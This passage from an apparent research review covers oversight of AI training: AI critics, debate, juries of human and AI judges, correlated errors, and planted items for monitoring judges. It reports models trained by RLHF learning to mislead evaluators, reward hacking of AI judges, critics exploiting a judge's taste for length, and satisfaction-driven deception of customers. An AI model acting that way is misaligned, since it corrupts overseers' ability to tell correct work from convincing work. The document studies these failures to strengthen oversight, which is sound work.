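In the successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. Instead, it summarised the critic's opinion like a witness statement. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more.

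Verdicts rarely changed after the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain, which suggests that an independent check helps judges more than additional text does.

All of these judges were AI models, and Elasky and colleagues describe their two conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The advice to verify may also be harder for people to follow, since a non-expert can't necessarily work through a program to see whether a criticism is right. A critic for human judges should therefore give an example the judges can test, such as an input on which the program fails.

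### Missed and invented flaws

People find more flaws when an AI critic helps them. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find mistakes in summaries they would otherwise have missed, including mistakes that other people had planted to mislead them. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested AI critics on computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

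A better interface can also help. In a controlled study, *ExCritique* (2026) found that people identified more faulty AI-written explanations in a short, timed task when they used a visual critiquing tool than when they used a simpler one.

Scientific peer review is a harder test. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises the results. Reviews by GPT-5.2, since overtaken by newer models, scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and supporting evidence, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were correct less often than the human reviewer's. One of the scientists thought that the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but that the human reviews made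 points that "can only come from years of experience".

Critics can also miss most of the errors in a paper. On SPOT, a 2025 collection of 91 author-confirmed errors in published papers, no model tested at the time found more than 21.1% of the errors. At best, about one in 16 of a model's criticisms (6.1%) matched a confirmed error. Some of the others may have been real flaws that nobody had listed, and newer models should do better. Still, a judge who had to check 16 criticisms to find one confirmed error might soon stop checking.

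How much a judge should trust a criticism depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a critic objects to 60% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones. If half of all arguments are flawed, an objection is justified 75% of the time. If only 10% are flawed, it is justified 25% of the time, and a judge who believed every objection would reject three sound arguments for each flawed one. When the critic does not object, the chance of a flaw falls only from 10% to about 5%.

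Consulting more AI critics may not catch many of the flaws that the first one misses. In the peer-review study, AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did.

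## Pooling the verdicts of several judges

Asking several judges instead of one also helps less when their errors overlap, because a majority vote cancels only the mistakes they don't share.

### The arithmetic of majority voting

Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently. All three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five such judges the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and with seven, 71.0%. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided its members vote independently and each is right more than half the time.

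A panel corrects errors that are scattered among its judges but amplifies errors they share, because a majority is less reliable than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. If a persuasive falsehood lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of seven only 29.0%.

Real work will include questions on which judges do well and questions that fool most of them. In this invented example, one question in five comes with a persuasive falsehood:

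| Questions | Share of all questions | One judge is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 70% | 87% |
| With a persuasive falsehood | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 71% |

The panel is more accurate overall than a single judge, but it gets nearly all the persuasive falsehoods wrong, and adding judges can never raise its accuracy above 80%. Training a model on the panel's verdicts would make this worse, because it would reward persuasive falsehoods more often. They win 97% of the time before the panel, compared with 80% before one judge. Once just over half of the questions contain such a falsehood, the panel does worse than a single judge.

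Liu and colleagues give an idea of how strongly a shared influence can sway judges. In some of their AI-written debates about detective stories, they gave one side a rhetorical device: padding, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. If seven independent judges would each otherwise be equally likely to choose either side, an 8.6-point shift in each judge's probability shifts the probability of a majority for that side by about 18 points. Liu and colleagues used only devices that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a device chosen at random would probably have a smaller effect.

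### Juries for debate

Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debate is vulnerable when the judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. His partial remedy is "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate. A jury helps if the jurors' errors are largely uncorrelated, but can make things worse if the jurors share biases.

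A jury can outvote a member who falls for a trick that most people see through. A trick that fools 30% of people will fool a majority of seven independent jurors only 13% of the time, but this rises to 87% for a trick that fools 70% of people. Juries are therefore a good defence against tricks that exploit individual quirks, but a poor one against tricks that work on most people, such as padding an argument.

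*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) does not specify how low systematic error must be, so it is hard to say how much of it a jury would have to remove. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors also argue that a jury must withstand the worst claims a debater could find, not just do well on average over ordinary claims.

### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues tested the idea with the people who had read their debates about unfamiliar science. After the experiments, they sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then worked out how each group would have voted.

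| Way of combining verdicts | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, but they combine the effect of the debate with the effect of pooling. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time by majority vote, almost exactly the 62.5% that the groups achieved. Pooling therefore seems to have added about four points to the accuracy of a single judge. This estimate is uncertain, because with 72 groups the 95% interval around 62.5% runs from about 51% to 74%.

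The members' initial beliefs mattered more. In half of the groups, most members had started with the correct general belief about the topic, and these groups were right 83% of the time after the debate. Where most members had started with the false belief, the debate raised the groups' accuracy from 19% to 42%, but a majority vote still favoured the error they shared.

In the weighted vote, each verdict counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, so one judge with a confidence of 95 could outvote two at 40 and 50. The weighted vote gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did, which is weak evidence for weighting.

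Discussion did not make judges more accurate. In another part of the experiment, 127 people judged a debate alone and then discussed it for 3 to 10 minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Their average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 by the end of the discussion. When people instead discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

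Earlier research was more favourable to discussion. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joaquín Navajas and others in which one minute of small-group discussion improved people's collective estimates. Perhaps the results differ because people estimating a quantity may each know something useful, while people who have all just read the same debate have little new information to share.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

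An organisation can also discard the verdicts that judges are unsure of. In Carro's debate and discussion data, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of 85 or more raises accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%. This leaves only 27.6% of the verdicts, and the discarded ones must have been right about 56% of the time.

At that rate, an organisation pays for 3.6 verdicts for each one it keeps. For slightly less, it could ask three judges about every question, which would give about 67% accuracy if their errors were independent. Filtering produces more accurate verdicts but leaves many questions unanswered, probably the harder ones.

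Both filtering and weighting rely on confident judges being right more often. That was true here, but in the detective debates of Liu and colleagues the most confident people were right less than half the time. Consultancy in Carro's experiment also raised people's confidence without making them more accurate, so a persuasive adviser's errors could count for more in a confidence-weighted vote.

### How many judges a panel is worth

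The cost of shared errors can be expressed as the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Shared errors make the average of n verdicts less stable. The formula gives the effective number, which is how many independent verdicts would have an equally stable average.

| Correlation between errors (r) | 3 judges | 7 judges | Upper limit for any number |
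|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | none |
| .2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5 |
| .4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| .7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

With r = .7, seven judges count as about 1.3 independent ones, and a thousand would count as hardly more. In the invented example with persuasive falsehoods, r is about .17 only because the same questions fool everyone, so the seven judges count as 3.5. The effective number measures how much the votes repeat each other, not whether the judges' accuracy on a particular question is above or below 50%.

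*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited AI juries made by asking one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the errors in a model's repeated votes correlated at .66 to .71 for the MiniMax family and .94 to .97 for the Qwen3 family. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Across two sets of comparisons, a formula that allowed for the correlation predicted the juries' accuracy to within two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine.

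Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at .39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the first five provided 90% of that. The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of language questions, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. However, an organisation needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

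When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

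Panels of people appeared to be about twice as independent, with ten people equivalent to 4 to 6 independent judges. But Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. This method counts a misconception as correct if most people share it, so it can't detect the errors that matter most for a human jury.

Other studies of AI judges support this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that small juries were not reliably better than their best members on any of seven sets of questions. In 82 of 83 cases where one AI judge had made an error with high confidence, a jury of three other models gave the same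 wrong answer. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, but otherwise a second AI opinion would have been almost useless for catching them.

### Discussion among AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge their debates. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, so they had less room to improve than people did.

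Carro and colleagues set up panels in which they told some judges to hold the true general belief about a topic and others the false one, with one side outnumbering the other by a single judge. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges given the true belief were right 97% of the time after the debate, compared with 4% for judges given the false one. Half of the panels had a majority with the false belief, so majority voting could hardly score much above 50%. It scored 53.8%, and panels of seven did not do significantly better. This shows that majority voting fails when most judges share an error, but it doesn't show how well AI panels would do without planted beliefs.

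Discussion made the copies conform. A judge who disagreed with the majority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, these figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In the three-judge panels of copies that did not have to agree, dissenters gave up a right answer more often (26% of the time) than they corrected a wrong one (18%).

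In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, by contrast, dissenters with the wrong answer corrected it 28% of the time, while those with the right answer gave it up only 11% of the time. Discussion raised these judges' accuracy from 58% to 64%. But the judges also had invented demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of the personas. Carro and colleagues did not test voting without discussion in these varied panels.

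Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found a similar weakness in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Several of these models chose an answer when the prompt included a claim that most people preferred it. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge, so combining the two would not make their errors independent.

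### Whether AI judges overrate empty text

If AI models are easily impressed by empty arguments, adding them to a panel could introduce a shared error. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave several models the pseudo-profound sentences that Pennycook and colleagues had used with people. GPT-4 rated the sentences 3.70 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.56 for people.

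Much of this was leniency, because GPT-4 also overrated mundane sentences and motivational quotations by about as much. Four other models overrated nonsense more than the other sentences, or overrated only nonsense, which suggests they were worse at telling the two apart. Another model, Tk-Instruct, underrated everything. Llama 2 gave higher ratings with RLHF training than without it, but one pair of models is weak evidence that RLHF was the cause.

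Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference. But when the instructions included one or three worked examples, its ratings of nonsense fell to human levels, while its ratings of the other sentences did not change significantly. GPT-4 could already distinguish nonsense from the other sentences, and a few examples were enough to clarify the task. Thomas (2026), a student project with 600 statements, suggests that when models seem to recognise depth, they are detecting abstract vocabulary.

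These models are old, and newer ones appear to be better at rejecting nonsense. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, measures how often models object to questions that make no sense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted at least half of such questions until late 2025, when Claude models began to object to more than 70% of them, and later to more than 90%. GPT and Gemini models still accepted more of them than Claude models did.

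Three AI judges grade the test's answers. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports that the judges agree roughly 80% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often they are all wrong together. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, argues that the scores mix the ability to detect nonsense with a willingness to refuse openly. A model that notices the problem but politely tries to help anyway would lose points.

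Neither test asks a model to judge somebody else's argument. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) is a closer comparison. It added meaningless text to answers that an AI system then scored. Restating the scenario or the skill under test had almost no effect on the scores, and only new, meaningful information raised them. Resistance to that kind of padding is encouraging, but it may not extend to jargon that seems to fill a gap in an argument.

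### Setting up a panel

Three to five judges are usually enough. If judges are independent and each is right 60% of the time, going from one judge to three adds 4.8 percentage points to their accuracy as a group, while going from five to seven adds 2.8. Shared errors reduce both gains. An organisation can also ask judges one at a time and stop when an answer has three votes. This gives the same verdicts as always asking five, but needs about 4.1 judges on average.

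Choosing better judges may improve accuracy more than adding judges. In the screening example, selecting judges with a 20-item work sample raised average accuracy from 60% to about 67%. Three independent judges at that level would reach 74% by majority vote, which is higher than seven unscreened judges would reach.

Variety helps only if it leads judges to make different mistakes, and the organisers can check this with a pilot on questions with known answers. Kohli found that the effective number of judges settled after about 200 questions and advises caution when it is less than half the actual number. The organisers should also look at the questions most judges got wrong, because adding more judges like them won't correct those answers. If the judges' initial beliefs about a subject are known, the panel should include people from both sides.

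Judges can also share errors because they all read a debate in the same order. In the detective debates, accuracy depended heavily on who spoke first. If half the panel reads each order, neither debater can win over the whole panel because of its place in the order alone.

Panels that mix people and AI models may be less prone to shared errors than panels of AI models alone. Carro and colleagues cite 2025 work by Axel Abels and Tom Lenaerts in which mixed groups outperformed both people alone and AI models alone. With mixed panels too, it is better to combine separate verdicts than to have the people and models discuss the question first.

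Judges should privately record a verdict and a confidence rating before they hear from anyone else. If they then discuss the case, the organisers should use the first vote unless a pilot shows that the later one is more accurate. Panels should not have to agree, because a forced consensus hides dissent that might have pointed to an error.

Confidence weights should also come from the pilot. For independent judges, the ideal weight is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that a verdict is right. In Carro's data, a verdict with a confidence of at least 85 would count between four and five times as much as one below 85. If stated confidence were used directly as the weight, a verdict at 90 would count only 1.8 times as much as one at 50. If confident judges in the pilot are no more accurate than the rest, every vote should count equally.

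A unanimous vote still needs checking when a mistake would be serious. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a rule for AI judges that assess factual claims without sources. If a test shows that the judges tend to miss the same false claims, their riskier approvals are checked separately against evidence. The same rule makes sense for human judges, because a source document can expose an error that the whole panel shares.

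## Checking judges while a model learns from their verdicts

A test of a judge or panel applies only to the kind of material used in the test, and training a model on their verdicts changes the material they go on to judge. A model trained on approval produces more of whatever its judges accept, including the particular wrong answers they fail to catch. By contrast, the websites that supplied Pennycook's pseudo-profound sentences would have produced the same mixture whatever the participants thought of it.

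### How approval can rise while approved answers get worse

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and judges approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Training then raises approval of wrong answers to 60% and changes nothing else.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers approved | 40% | 60% |
| All answers approved | 68% | 74% |
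| Approved answers that are correct | 82% | 76% |
| Verdicts that are right | 74% | 68% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.10 | 0.59 |

A developer who looked only at the approval rate would think that the model had improved.

This can happen without any change in the judges. Suppose the wrong answers are of two kinds. Judges approve 30% of the first kind, which makes up four fifths of the wrong answers, and 80% of the second, which makes up the rest, so they approve 40% overall. If each round of training makes each kind more common in proportion to its approval, the second kind grows from 20% of the wrong answers to 40% and then to 64%. Approval of wrong answers rises to 50% and then 62%, although every judge would still give the same verdict on any particular answer. (The example assumes that the model can't solve these questions, so training only changes which wrong answers it gives.)

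### Evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, because they knew the right answers or could check them automatically. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. The judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

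For the reading task, the researchers tried rewards from a model of how people had judged arguments about such passages, and from a model of general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests similar to the checks their evaluators usually made.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
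|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of all answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and still judged them less accurately. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness, it improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

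They also tried to identify the incorrect programs with a detector based on the model's internal activity. It did little better than chance, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A detector that works on artificial deception may therefore miss errors that arise in ordinary training.

However, the training itself had serious flaws. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll inspected the code and describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, from ICLR Blogposts. In the reading task, the model that supplied the reward never received the passage, so it couldn't reward answers for being correct. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. It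 therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, but gave both models the whole passage, used a newer base model and instructed it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it was about 50% after training in the original experiment. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions therefore explain part of the difference. The researchers did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two set-ups. In programming, the original training had cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions.

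The human verdicts are still evidence that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models. But the reward in this experiment could hardly depend on correctness, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to well-run training. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team considers the missing information part of the design. Human judges often lack the time or documents to check an answer, so the experiment is a useful warning about training on their verdicts. Before training starts, developers should confirm that both the judges and any model of their preferences have enough information to recognise a correct answer.

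Experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues also provide human evidence that doesn't depend on this set-up. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. When people talked with open-weight models, choosing among at least 12 possible replies by this prediction moved their opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. With leading commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points. Selecting for people's reactions therefore works, though it usually makes replies less accurate. The effect here was modest, but choosing among a dozen replies is much weaker selection than a long training run.

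### Rating an answer after seeing what happened

*Machine Bullshit* reports another case in which ratings diverged from truth, this time in a simulated shop. After RLHF, more than 80% of the assistant's answers received the highest satisfaction rating, but the association between the facts available to the model and its claims fell from 0.58 to 0.27. On this scale, 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

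*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the earlier work that produced the models, used a larger AI model rather than people to play the customer and give those ratings. The result is good evidence about what rewarding immediate satisfaction can do, but only indirect evidence about human judges.

As a remedy, the earlier work also tested delaying the rating until the evaluator had learned how the purchase turned out. The researchers scored each purchase −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the average score fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. With delayed ratings, both rose. Real people in an online study also made better purchases with the model trained this way, and were more satisfied.

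The method helps because what an assistant says can change a customer's expectations but not whether a television has the right screen. In many oversight tasks, a judge can similarly wait until a program has run on new data, or until someone has repeated an experiment, before giving the verdict used in training. Waiting doesn't help a judge decide whether a powerful system is safe to release, because the outcome may be the harm the judge was supposed to prevent.

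### Training with a critic

Debate can help during training as well as when a judge decides a single case. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of human raters, and reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better.) The judge read only the solution in one condition and also read a criticism of it in the other. A second copy of the model wrote the criticism and received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

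Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions, and its verdicts depended less and less on whether the solutions were correct. The model's accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones remained stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

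| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, which is 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The stability is more valuable, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and need a method that does little damage if they train for too long.

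Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The weaker judge lost accuracy faster, but letting the model reply to the criticism made up for much of the weakness. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as in an ordinary preference rating, than when it read only one.

When critics could write as much as they liked, they won almost every case by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave a critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, in which the model became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge. They point out that the model could solve most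 of that experiment's easier problems before training, and they think this led Wells's team to limit how much the model could reason.

These results are encouraging for debate, but the judge was an AI model and every problem had a definite answer. People overlook different things than AI judges do, and questions of safety or policy have fewer facts to check. An organisation that trains with a critic still has to measure whether its own judges remain accurate.

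### Errors in unknown places

Two lines of work from the UK AI Security Institute explain why that measurement is difficult. Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training judges carefully would improve supervision but probably wouldn't be enough. Training a model on reviewers' verdicts leaves the errors that reviewers miss, and some of those errors may be unlike anything a human colleague would do. For example, an AI doing research might give a test file a name that lets the model being tested recognize the test. AI systems may also design the safety measures that later research tries to improve, so a flaw that reviewers miss in one measure could affect all the work built on it.

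Other sciences usually recover from their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because a wrong verdict could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

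Researchers at the institute have also proposed a form of debate that tolerates some human errors even if nobody knows which answers are wrong. Suppose people answer at most 1% of questions wrongly. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may commit in advance to a rule that picks out up to 1% of the questions, and then replace the judge's answers to those questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if the answers to any 1% of questions were wrong, so a claim that depends on a single doubtful judgement would usually lose.

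The proposal depends heavily on what the 1% is a share of. If people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters may steer every debate towards those questions, and the judge could then be wrong nearly all the time. If the 1% covers a huge range of possible questions, Bob can use all his allowed errors on the few that matter in one debate, and Alice may be unable to win even when she is right. The design is still theoretical, but the first problem means that organisations need to measure judges' errors on the questions and arguments that the trained system produces.

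### Planting answers from the current model

A planted item is a case with a known answer that the organisers mix into a judge's ordinary work without telling the judge. It resembles a case from a work-sample test, but it measures how well judges are doing now rather than when they applied.

The answers used to check judges should come from the current version of the model. In Wen's experiment, the same people judged answers from before and after training, so checking them only on the old answers could have shown no problem. Some old answers are still useful for comparison. Judges who get worse on both old and new answers are probably tired or rushing, but if they get worse only on the new ones, the model's answers have become harder to judge.

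Judges may miss errors because of limited attention or limited expertise, two of the five bottlenecks in human supervision that Voudouris and colleagues list. To help show which is responsible, the organisers can run a second test, giving the missed items to similar judges with no time limit. If these judges catch the errors, longer sessions or a lighter workload may be enough. If they don't, the judges need better evidence, a critic or help from a specialist.

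Programs with hidden tests and mathematics problems with known solutions are easy to plant. For harder research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of question for oversight experiments, and both would also suit planted items. The first kind has answers that an expert can judge easily but an outsider can't. The second comes from a finished research project whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. The organisers ask the current model either kind of question and plant its answer unedited.

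Planted questions and their known answers must stay out of the training data, or the model will improve on those questions without improving elsewhere. Planted questions should also look like the rest of the work, so that judges don't take special care over them. Even then, judges' accuracy on planted questions probably overstates their accuracy on the rest, because questions with known answers tend to be easier to check.

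### How many planted items are enough

Suppose judges were right on 70% of planted items when training began, and the organisers want to notice a fall to 60%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of planted verdicts they need in each period is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

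Here 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Detecting smaller falls requires a much larger sample.

| Fall in accuracy | Planted verdicts per period |
|---|---|
| 70% to 65% | 1,377 |
| 70% to 60% | 356 |
| 70% to 55% | 163 |
| 70% to 50% | 93 |

If one verdict in 20 is on a planted item, judges have to give about 7,100 verdicts to produce 356 on planted items. At nine minutes each, those 356 alone take 53 hours.

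These totals are for all the judges together. If ten judges share the 356 items, each sees about 36, and a judge who gets 70% of those right could have a true accuracy as low as 55% or as high as 85%. The formula assumes a different item for every verdict. If three judges see each item and their errors correlate at .2, the organisers need about 500 verdicts rather than 356, because the judges partly repeat each other's mistakes.

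Measuring judges' approval of wrong answers separately means far fewer planted answers are needed. In the example where approval rose from 68% to 74%, the judges' overall accuracy fell only from 74% to 68%, and detecting that takes 897 planted verdicts per period. But their approval of wrong answers rose from 40% to 60%, which takes only 97 planted wrong answers to detect. A sensible plan is therefore to plant about 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones each period. The correct ones help detect whether judges have become too strict, although 100 will reliably reveal only a large change, such as a fall in approval from 80% to 62%.

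### Comparing approval with accuracy

Approval rates take no extra work to collect, but they mean little by themselves because they can rise either when the model improves or when judges approve more wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time has a 68% approval rate if judges approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If its accuracy rises to 85% and the judges don't change, approval rises to 74%, and 92% of approved answers are correct. Approval also rises to 74% if accuracy stays at 70% but judges start approving 60% of wrong answers, and then only 76% of approved answers are correct. Planted items and expert checks of ordinary work help distinguish these two cases.

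To check the judges, the organisers take a random sample of recent answers and have specialists judge them again, without a time limit and without seeing the first verdict. Most of the sample should be approved answers, since training rewards those. It should include some that judges approved with complete confidence, because in Wen's reading task, evaluators were more often 100% confident in wrong answers after the model was trained.

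Expert checks are too expensive to use for detecting small changes, because distinguishing 82% correct from 76% takes more than 700 approved answers in each period. They are mainly useful for finding kinds of error that the planted items don't include, and each new kind should be added to the next set. Specialists can also be fooled. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who look through a few examples may conclude that a misleading model has improved. Two specialists should therefore judge each answer separately, with access to the sources and to any later outcome.

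### When to stop training

The organisers should write their stopping rules before training begins, when nobody yet has a promising model to defend. Training should pause if judges' approval of wrong planted answers rises significantly above its starting level, or if their approval of ordinary answers keeps rising but the experts find no improvement. The rules should also set a fixed limit on how many wrong answers judges may approve, because the starting level may already be too high for a task where mistakes are dangerous.

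Each check should compare the judges' results with those from the start of training. If accuracy falls by two points in each of five periods, no single drop will look alarming, but the total loss will be ten points. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the risk to 0.5% per check reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of wrong answers needed to detect a rise from 40% to 60% from 97 to 165. An organisation that can pause training easily may prefer to accept more false alarms.

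During a pause, no new verdicts should go into training. The developers can return to the last version of the model that passed the checks, and experts can review what judges have approved since then. Replacing a few judges is unlikely to solve the problem if most judges have become less accurate, as in Wen's experiment. It would be better to start by giving judges a critic or better access to evidence, or by waiting until outcomes are known.

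Training should resume only after judges using the new arrangement do well on fresh planted items, including answers from the version that caused the alarm. If developers keep adjusting the training until the same items produce good results, they are selecting for success on those items, much as the training had selected for approval. They should set aside some items that nobody uses until the final decision about the model.
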